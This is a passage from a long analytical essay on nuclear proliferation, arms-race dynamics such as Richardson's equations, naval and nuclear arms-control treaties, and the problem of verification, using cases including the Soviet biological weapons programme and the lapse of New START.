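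Sagan also doubts the official explanation that South Africa gave up its weapons because the threat to it had receded. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His officials took the weapons apart and burned the programme's records before international inspectors arrived. Sagan infers that they feared leaving a bomb to a government led by the African National Congress, and perhaps also that white extremists would seize one. Those fears probably explain the secrecy, but the agreement on Namibia was already in place by September 1989, so a reduced threat could still have contributed to the decision.

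In South Korea the decisive influence was its ally, the United States. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division of about 20,000 troops and told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence. Park's government arranged to buy a plant from France that could have supplied bomb material. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including loans and military support. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French contract in January 1976. Some years later Waltz reported that many South Korean officials thought they would lose more in American support than they would gain from a bomb.

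Park Chung-hee had started seeking a bomb because American protection seemed to be weakening. He stopped because continuing could have lost South Korea the rest of it, which would have been worse than having no bomb. The alliance both reduced South Korea's demand for a bomb and gave Washington a way to punish the country for seeking one.

### What the statistics can show

Several researchers have tested these explanations across all countries. They usually treat each country in each year as one observation and estimate how its circumstances change the chance that it starts a programme or acquires a weapon. In 2004 Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak ties to the world economy were all associated with a greater likelihood of seeking nuclear weapons. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reported in 2007 that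 technical capacity and security concerns helped predict which countries started programmes, and that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one.

Technical capacity matters in these results, so demand is only part of the explanation. A poor country without engineers cannot build a bomb however much it wants one. But among the countries that can, rivalry and the lack of a protector help identify which ones try.

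Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions work mostly by deterring countries from starting a weapons programme, so their record looks poor if one counts only the countries that were sanctioned, such as Pakistan and North Korea. Countries that depended on the United States mostly avoided starting one after it made sanctions a credible threat in the late 1970s. Those that went ahead either expected no sanctions or were willing to bear them.

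All of these studies have very few cases. Only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, so a different judgement about one or two of them, or about the year a programme began, can change the result.

### What the treaty and the alliances did

In November 1962, a month after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy authorised talks with the Soviet Union on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons (Bundy, 1962, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*). The talks eventually led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

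A simple example shows how such a treaty can reduce demand. Suppose that being the only armed state in a region is worth 4 points a year, that having no weapons on either side is worth 3, and that having them on both sides is worth 2. Over twenty years, restraint on both sides brings each state 60 points. A state that breaks out and remains alone for w years before its neighbour catches up gets

4w + 2(20 − w) = 40 + 2w

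It gains only if w is more than ten. Inspectors shorten w by warning the neighbour, so a state that wants to be the only nuclear power in its region may still prefer the treaty. A state that expects its neighbour to cheat undetected has no such reason to hold back.

The treaty may also have worked in the ways Sagan's other two models predict. It created foreign ministry officials whose careers depended on it, and gave opponents of a bomb an international promise to defend. It also changed what counted as respectable. Sagan argues that without the treaty, a nuclear Ukraine would have been classed with France and China, and American payments for dismantling its weapons would have looked like a foreign government buying them.

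Governments chose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes it hard to tell how much of the restraint since 1968 the treaty caused. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons and never signed. Countries with no interest in the bomb gave up little by signing, so members would have built fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. The United States, by contrast, gave its strongest security guarantees to countries in serious danger, such as West Germany and South Korea, so a simple comparison with safer countries may understate how much the guarantees helped.

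Both also developed during the Cold War, when two superpowers protected and supervised much of the world. Waltz doubted that American opposition was decisive, since the United States had helped Britain, tolerated Israel's bomb and continued nuclear trade with India without setting off a rush for nuclear weapons. He did think a guarantee backed by American troops was the strongest means of persuasion, but that the United States did not have the resources to offer many more.

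### Allies that are reconsidering

Some of those allies now debate whether they can still rely on the guarantee. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that the country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the treaty, and the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning. Opinion polls in South Korea have often found about 70 per cent in favour of the country having its own bomb.

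In March 2025, with American support for Europe in doubt, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland should look into the possibilities offered by nuclear weapons. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed talks on extending French nuclear protection to other European countries. This fits the security model, which predicts that a threatened state that loses confidence in one protector will look for another or consider arming itself.

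As of December 2026, none of the allies that have debated building a bomb has built one. Public support is a weak guide to what they will do, since as many as 45 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in the summer of 1993 and the government still gave them up. Poll questions also rarely mention that building a bomb might lead to sanctions or lost protection. But according to the comparison of the three models, the United States should not count on norms or democratic institutions to restrain allies whose enemies are building more nuclear weapons.

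The behaviour of the largest nuclear powers adds to the pressure on other countries to arm. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson in 1965, thought that other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025) warned that no treaty would limit American and Russian strategic forces unless a new agreement replaced New START. New START expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal has been growing.

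### Two hundred governments and an expensive weapon

The nuclear record is good evidence that many governments will forgo a weapon they could build, but much weaker evidence that cost does not matter, because nuclear weapons never became cheap. Even a country able to build one needs years of work, a large budget and plants that other countries may notice. South Korea's programme took long enough for American officials to find out about it and stop it.

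India's debate suggests that price does affect demand. Shastri opposed a bomb after the Chinese test partly because of its estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, who led the atomic energy commission and wanted a bomb, said that fifty would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating bomb material. Legislators who favoured a bomb quoted the figure in parliament, evidently thinking that a lower price would win votes, and Shastri rebuked them for it.

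The record also covers only about 200 governments. Each has territory and a population to lose, and most depend on trade, aid or alliances that others can threaten to withdraw. Few of these pressures would work on individuals in the world Bostrom imagines, where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Schell thought political barriers could hold back governments, but warned in The Nation that the bomb might soon be within reach of smaller groups, and that the barriers would then have to be much stronger.

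## When does a buildup become a race?

Two rivals that arm may each stop at some level, or each may keep adding weapons because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations to describe the difference while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

### Richardson's equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of two countries, and t for time. The model, as Smith (2020) sets it out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, has one equation for each country:

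dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast that country's arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

If both countries have grievances, their arms settle at a fixed level when ab is greater than kl, and otherwise grow without limit. An example in which one country adds 100 weapons shows why. With k and l at 0.5 and a and b at 0.6, its rival will eventually want 83 more, the first country will then want another 69, and the responses will shrink toward zero. With a and b lowered to 0.4, the rival will want 125 more and the first country another 156, so each response is larger than the last.

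The table shows what each country has if both start with nothing, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10.

| Restraint (a and b) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 79 | 126 | 173 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 400 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 172 | 639 | 5,360 | no limit |

With a and b both at 0.51, the two arsenals would settle at 1,000 each, ten times the level at 0.6. A modest loss of restraint can therefore produce very large arsenals even when the buildup would eventually stop. A loss of restraint on just one side can also keep the buildup from stopping. If a falls to 0.4 while b stays at 0.6, their product is 0.24, just below the 0.25 needed to stop it, and both arsenals grow for ever, though very slowly.

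The stability condition does not include grievances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, points out that two contented countries can still race. If g and h are −10, meaning that each side would rather disarm, and a and b are 0.4, both countries will disarm when each has 90 weapons but build more when each has 110. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

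Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million on defence in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. He assumed that trade between the two alliances created goodwill that offset some of their arms spending, and estimated the offset at about £195 million. Spending exceeded that figure by £4 million in 1909, and by £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in the next four years. The excess at least doubled each year, as the equations predict for an unstable race.

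The fit is striking, but it rests on five years of budgets and a baseline that Richardson estimated from the same budgets. Smith adds that steady exponential growth could equally come from pressures within each country, such as a politically influential arms industry, or from both sides responding to a third party. Most surveys of later research find little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan were a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became openly nuclear-armed.

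### How cheaper weapons enter the equations

Richardson described a and b as the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. If a weapon becomes cheaper, keeping the same number is less of a burden, so a and b should fall, while a rival's weapons remain as frightening as before. In the example, lowering a and b from 0.6 to 0.4 turns a buildup that would have stopped at 100 into one that never stops.

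This depends on what a and b measure. Smith notes that a could instead be the speed at which a country moves towards the number of weapons it wants, or the inertia of its bureaucracy. A lower price need not change either. A government that wants only 200 warheads will not start a race just because the two-hundredth was cheap. This is the argument about demand, put in the model's terms.

Richardson also assumed that each country's restraint stays the same however much it builds. According to Smith, Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that new military technologies with increasing returns to scale would make his approach obsolete. Increasing returns mean that a larger effort yields more for each unit of cost. There could then be two stable levels, one with few arms and one with many, and a treaty might move both countries from the higher to the lower. Increasing returns seem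 to describe factories that build more factories better than Richardson's constant coefficients do. They also give countries a reason to agree on limits early, before either side has passed the level at which building more becomes easier.

Governments also take time to react. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds this delay to a version of the model and finds that, once the delay passes certain critical values, the two sides can fall into repeating cycles of arming, exhaustion and renewed fear. A few years of falling budgets therefore would not prove that a race had ended.

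### When arming for defence alarms a rival

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when governments that do think, and want only to keep what they have, would still arm against each other. He argued that it depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a country can arm for defence without becoming better able to attack.

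The advantage affects an arms race by changing how much it costs to offset a rival's forces. Suppose a country can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents of its own. If the rival spends $100 million, the country needs to spend only $50 million. Each further response is smaller, so the buildup soon stops. If it costs $1.50 to offset each dollar, the $100 million leads to a response of $150 million and then one of $225 million. Through strategic reasoning, Jervis reached much the same threshold that Richardson had expressed in algebra.

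If attacking and defending forces look different, a peaceful country can show that it is peaceful by buying only fortifications, for example. Its neighbours will also get some warning if it starts to buy something else. Combining the two conditions gives four situations:

| | Rivals can tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Rivals cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Peaceful states can arm safely and recognise each other | Each side's arms cause some alarm, but small responses are enough |
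| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states get warning, but may find defence too expensive | Any buildup looks like a threat and calls for a large, quick response |

Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, even though these seem purely defensive because they can be used only when enemy planes come within range. General-purpose factories are even harder to classify, because a plant that could switch within days from making interceptors to making missiles would reveal little about its owner's intentions.

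Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. Before 1914 most European governments thought that the side that attacked first would win quickly, and they reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Richardson's best evidence comes from this period, when leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so it may not apply well to other periods.

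Jervis thought nuclear weapons had much the same effect as a strong advantage for defence. A country can protect its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival would have to spend to destroy it, so it has no purely military need to match every increase in the rival's arsenal. He accepted that governments might still build more to protect allies or to show resolve.

### Why the American stockpile grew so fast

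The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950. By 1962 it had 25,540, and by 1967 it had 31,255, its highest total, according to the US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The stockpile doubled about every 22 months from 1950 to 1962, then grew by about 4 per cent a year until 1967.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and had far fewer weapons than the United States throughout this period. The weapons the Soviets actually had were too few to explain an American buildup on this scale.

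Series production is part of the explanation. After the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War in 1950, the American government approved greatly expanding the plants that made bomb material. Most of their output came years later, when the government had already paid the fixed cost and each further weapon was comparatively cheap. Designs also improved quickly. According to Bukharin, in *The changing Russian and US nuclear warhead production complexes*, both superpowers often replaced warheads before the end of their working lives.

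Replacement can make a steady arsenal look like a growing one. Soviet warheads reportedly lasted only about ten years. In *A Breakdown of Breakout* (2002), Bukharin calculates that a constant stockpile of 40,000 would have needed 4,000 new warheads a year. A rival that could see the factories but couldn't count the old warheads being taken apart might easily have mistaken this for a race. Bukharin doubts that the Soviet stockpile was ever constant, since it grew quickly until the mid-1980s and then began to shrink.

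American governments also responded to weapons that the Soviet Union did not have. In the mid-1950s intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers by about 1960, but it deployed fewer than two hundred. After it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans feared a "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of the first satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. By then the United States was building its own missiles in large numbers, and it later deployed a thousand of one type, the Minuteman.

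In Richardson's equations, y would have to stand for the Soviet force that Americans feared they would face several years later. Weapons took so long to build that governments had to rely on such forecasts, because a government that waited for certainty might respond too late. Faster production would let a government wait longer before responding, but would also make a forecast for the following year much less reliable.

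Rivalry between the armed services added to the demand. The air force wanted bombs and missiles, the navy wanted missile submarines and nuclear depth charges, and the army wanted nuclear artillery. Each also had a theory of war that favoured its own weapons. In a 1957 study, navy analysts argued that deterrence should rest on destroying the enemy's population, which would take at most 1,000 megatons. Aiming at the enemy's nuclear forces would take at least 10,000 megatons and, according to a later version of the study, would make the number of weapons America needed depend on how many the enemy built. The navy's first submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities.

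The navy's self-interest does not make the argument wrong. A country that targets its rival's weapons needs more of its own whenever the rival builds more, so k is high. If it targets a fixed list of cities instead, k is close to zero, but the country is then threatening to kill the people who live in them.

### Wohlstetter's objection

Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that bombers could not easily survive a surprise attack. In 1974, he denied that the United States had been in an arms race. His two articles on the subject disputed the belief that Americans invariably overestimated Soviet forces and then overreacted.

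Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, summarises his check of 51 forecasts that two defence secretaries gave Congress after the missile gap. Soviet deployments eventually exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. On average, the number of Soviet missiles grew by at least twice as much as the secretaries expected.

He also found that the American effort was shrinking by most measures. Adjusted for inflation, spending on strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in the peak years of the late 1950s and early 1960s to under $7 billion in 1974. By 1972, the total explosive power of strategic weapons had fallen to two-fifths of its peak. The number of strategic warheads meant for attack rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, but their average power fell by more than three quarters.

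New technology had partly caused this decline. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads, and hidden submarines protected the force without more bombers. Wohlstetter cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had argued that innovation lets a government redirect its military budget instead of increasing it. A treaty that banned improvements could therefore push both sides into building more of what they already had.

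Wohlstetter accepted that rivalry between the armed services mattered, but he argued that it did not have to increase spending, since other parts of the government compete for the same money and some exist to cut budgets. The cancelled projects he cited include a nuclear-powered aircraft that the United States had worked on for ten years.

His evidence against an automatic spiral is strong, but his choice of years favours his case. His budget figures begin in 1956, after the stockpile had grown extremely fast for several years. They end in 1974, while the United States was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each, which more than doubled its strategic warheads during the 1970s. His spending and warhead data also cover only the American side. He acknowledged that Soviet strategic spending had risen fairly steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy.

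The official American totals support him on one point. Between 1967 and 1986 the American stockpile fell by a quarter, to 23,317 warheads, while the Soviet stockpile grew to about 40,000, according to an estimate Caughley cites. Richardson's equations with constant coefficients don't easily explain why the United States kept cutting after the Soviet Union had overtaken it. A more likely explanation is that American planners no longer thought a larger total was useful.

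Later writers disagree. Surveys of the statistics mostly support Wohlstetter's view that a mechanical exchange of action and reaction fits the data poorly. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who in 1990 called that scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and attributed arms programmes mainly to domestic causes. Caughley still describes an intensive nuclear arms race, but he means a competitive buildup between hostile states, which does not require both totals to rise every year. By that definition there clearly was a race, and its fastest phase was the American buildup of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was well behind.

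### A limit on ships that took years to build

Before the First World War, Britain's policy, written into law, was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. This tied the size of its fleet to its rivals' fleets, almost as a Richardson equation does. After the war, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning another round of battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, those three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also capped the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

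Governments could monitor the limit without inspectors. A battleship needed a very large dockyard, heavy armour plate and guns that only a few factories could make, and it took three years or more to build. If a rival started one in secret and its neighbours noticed a year later, they could still finish their own only a year behind it.

The treaty also made attack harder. The United States promised not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific, so an American fleet would have had to fight near Japan without strong bases. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, which would have been at a disadvantage far from home. A Japanese diplomat later said his country's principle was to have enough strength for defence but not for attack.

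The battleship limit held for over a decade, but the competition moved to other types of ship. The treaty restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but didn't limit their number, and the major navies soon began building cruisers right up to that size. The treaty did not limit submarines or destroyers. Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930.

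Small differences in the ratio caused resentment. At the 1930 conference Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the Americans offered 60. Japanese negotiators thought the difference could decide whether an American attack would succeed, and American naval officers agreed that 60 per cent would endanger Japan's control of its home waters. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

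Even then the slow pace of shipbuilding left time to respond. Japan laid down the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, hid it behind screens and kept its true size secret, but could not put it into service until December 1941. By then aircraft carriers had become more important. Two of those that attacked Pearl Harbor were built on hulls that Japan had laid down as a battleship and a battlecruiser and then converted, as the treaty allowed.

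Governments would have had less time under a limit on a weapon that took weeks to build. The cruisers raise a separate problem, because engineers can use a precise definition of the forbidden weapon to work out what they may still build.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped warheads, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, but both countries promised to stay within the limits.

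In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. The talks seem to have made no progress by August. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article marking six months without the treaty, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper that the two governments were not discussing the subject.

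The United States and Russia can both increase their deployed forces without making new warheads, by loading stored ones onto missiles and bombers they already have. The American stockpile held 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Subtracting the 1,550 deployed warheads allowed under New START leaves about 2,200. This is an upper limit on the reserve, because it includes short-range weapons, spares and bomber weapons that the treaty did not count individually. The United States could therefore at most roughly double its deployed strategic force, and the increase would probably be somewhat smaller.

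How quickly the United States could deploy its reserve warheads depends on the weapon. In 2001, American planners expected that deploying the readier part of the reserve would take from weeks to a year or more. Crews can load bombers at their bases, but a submarine has to come into port, and technicians must open silos one at a time. Some stored warheads also need new bottles of tritium, a radioactive gas that decays over time.

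Russia publishes no comparable figures. In 2002 Bukharin thought that Russia might be able to make 2,000 warheads in a year, but that by 2015 its missiles and bombers would have room for no more than 500 of them. Russia has since replaced many single-warhead missiles with a type that carries several, so it can probably load more than that now. The number of missiles and bombers would probably still limit a buildup, and building new ones is slow and hard to hide.

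Each side worries about the other's reserve. In July 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that New START had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its spare capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His account is self-serving, since Russia had itself suspended the treaty. But Russian experts had the same concern in 2002, when the United States chose to store many of the warheads it was removing from service.

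China was never a party to these limits. The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 warheads in 2024, which implies that it doubled about every two and a half years. The department expected more than 1,000 by 2030, which would be much slower growth. Caughley gives a lower figure, about 500, and notes that China strongly denies trying to match the two largest arsenals. But China has built about 300 new missile silos in its northern and western deserts.

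### Which conditions for a race now hold

A contest among three countries is harder to stabilise than a contest between two. In the earlier example, two countries that each have a restraint of 0.6 and a reaction of 0.5 would stop building up at some level. If there are three such countries and each reacts just as strongly to both rivals, its total reaction is 1.0, which exceeds its restraint, and all three arsenals grow without limit.

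Caughley describes a race that could start if the United States wanted as many weapons as Russia and China combined, while each of them insisted on matching the United States. If they started with 1,550 deployed American warheads, 1,550 Russian ones and 600 Chinese ones, the United States would build up to 2,150. If the other two matched that, it would want 4,300, and its target would keep doubling with every round. All three countries could meet their goals only if none of them had any weapons.

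The United States does not have to adopt that goal. If its submarines can survive any attack and still destroy what Russia and China value most, it can deter both without matching their combined total. But if it wants to be able to destroy their missiles on the ground, each new Chinese silo adds a target. How strongly Washington reacts to China's buildup therefore depends largely on what it chooses to target.

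Mistrust, Richardson's g and h, is clearly present. It has become harder to tell a restrained force from an expanded one, because a missile with one warhead can look much like a missile with three once its nose cone is on, and nobody now has a right to inspect either. Attack still has no decisive advantage while submarines remain hidden. Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, another Sputnik article, that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but that statement commits none of them to a numerical limit.

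Cost restrains the first step of a buildup much less than later ones. The United States and Russia have already paid for their stored warheads and the missiles that would carry them, so a sudden increase in deployed warheads would be cheap. After roughly one doubling, the United States would run out of stored warheads, and Russia would probably run out of room on its missiles even sooner. Either country would then need new warheads, submarines or missiles, which cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so its rivals would have time to notice them before they were deployed.

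## Can cheating be detected in time to answer it?

An arms limit protects its members only if they can act on a violation before it becomes decisive. Whether they can depends on three lengths of time:

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

Rivals who need four months to respond to a twelve-month breakout, for example, must detect it in under eight.

Detection depends partly on luck. Suppose inspectors have a one in five chance each month of finding a secret programme, and their governments need three months to respond. If breakout takes twelve months, the inspectors have nine months to find the programme and an 87 per cent chance of doing so in time. If breakout takes six months, the chance falls to 49 per cent, and if it takes three, they have no chance. Faster production leaves less time for detection because governments still need just as long to respond.

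The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets its deadlines in a similar way. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of weapon-usable material within about a month, but allows a year for uranium that would need much more processing.

Governments may also choose to respond slowly, in which case early warning is of little use. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations.

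### Why governments refuse inspections

Inspections shorten the time it takes to detect cheating, and they cost far less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom agree to them because the openness needed to prove compliance can also show a rival how to attack.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The state that might arm will keep to a deal if

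[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λA − k

This leaves out a factor that discounts the future. λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon. If the work fails, τ is the chance that the other side detects it in that period. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which the watching state can offer as a reward. A is how much better off the cheat is if armed than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

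Suppose S is 50, A is 100 and k is 1. If the secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side needs a 9 per cent chance of detecting it. The required chance of detection rises to 40 per cent if the chance of success is 30 per cent, and to 96 per cent if it is 50 per cent. It also rises with A, so a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

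Spies and satellites can sometimes gather enough information to detect cheating. If they cannot, the state being monitored has to admit inspectors, who may learn things that would help an enemy. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

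In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always make a deal if inspections gave away nothing of military use, however quickly one of them could arm. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would see a breakout at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This seems to contradict Gubrud's argument that speed by itself makes a limit unstable, but the model assumes that little arming can happen before the other side has a chance to react. That is reasonable for missiles and reactors, but not for a stock of weapons that doubles every few hours.

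Iraq is their most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

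Democracies have also worried about what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed them partly because they would have shown how low its war stocks were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower arrangements. At one production site, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

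But the missiles had hardly changed between the two rounds of talks. The Soviet leadership had changed, and under Mikhail Gorbachev it concluded that its generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Judgements about how dangerous an inspection would be are therefore partly political. In a later book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement.

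### Weapons that resemble ordinary industry

Some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

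| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006: no agreement |

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads as Soviet missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger, so the United States could stop asking for inspections. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could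 also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

Weapons that are cheap to replicate tend to end up in the bottom right corner of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Low marginal cost is one of the two features they use to identify a technology that spreads throughout the economy, and fast conversion from civilian to military use is one of the four features that make those uses hard to tell apart.

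Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of these technologies into 29 episodes and find strong support for their theory in 23. Some of that support is weaker than it sounds. They count motor vehicles as a success for the theory because no treaty limits them, but it is not clear that governments ever wanted one. Chemical and biological weapons are a bigger problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate modern versions of both as hard to distinguish from civilian products, rarely used by armed forces and closely related to a large civilian industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections while the Biological Weapons Convention has none, so technology can't be the whole explanation.

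### The Soviet programme under a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, after Nixon had given up the American programme, and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it provided no inspectors and no organisation to employ them. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

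The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that also did genuine pharmaceutical work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that it employed about 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. Some production plants were meant to start up only if war threatened, so an inspector could have visited one in peacetime without finding any weapons.

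The first strong evidence came from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological laboratory, and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly questioned the cause in March 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and later sent doctors abroad with medical records to support the story.

Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against the American programme, thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible. He and his colleagues could investigate in the city only in 1992 and 1993. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day, which pointed to an airborne release. Fifteen years passed between the outbreak and the publication of their full findings, even though the leak happened in a large city and killed dozens of people.

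Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological programme. The American and British governments complained to Moscow in 1990 but kept the complaint private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. In January 1991, Soviet officials let American and British experts visit four sites. The hosts denied everything, but the visitors, guided by Pasechnik's account, left convinced that the programme was offensive.

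In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the convention. He banned it by decree and blamed the military for the deaths. Alibek defected to the United States later that year. Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but these stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

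Other governments first voiced suspicion publicly about seven years after the expansion began, got an insider's account after sixteen years and obtained an admission after nineteen. The Soviet Union had produced weapons long before most of these disclosures, so the convention failed the test of timely detection. But the violation was never decisive, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country without that protection would have been in much greater danger.

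From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. This objection fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off well, since Washington found the inspections too intrusive to accept but still too weak to reassure it. In biology, the same equipment can serve a brewery, a vaccine maker or a weapons programme, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article also attributes the protocol's failure partly to ordinary politics, including a dispute over export controls.

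Governments returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft report by late August, at least informally. But none of it binds them until they accept the whole report, and any delegation can block it. Russia and Iran have raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about legally binding measures.

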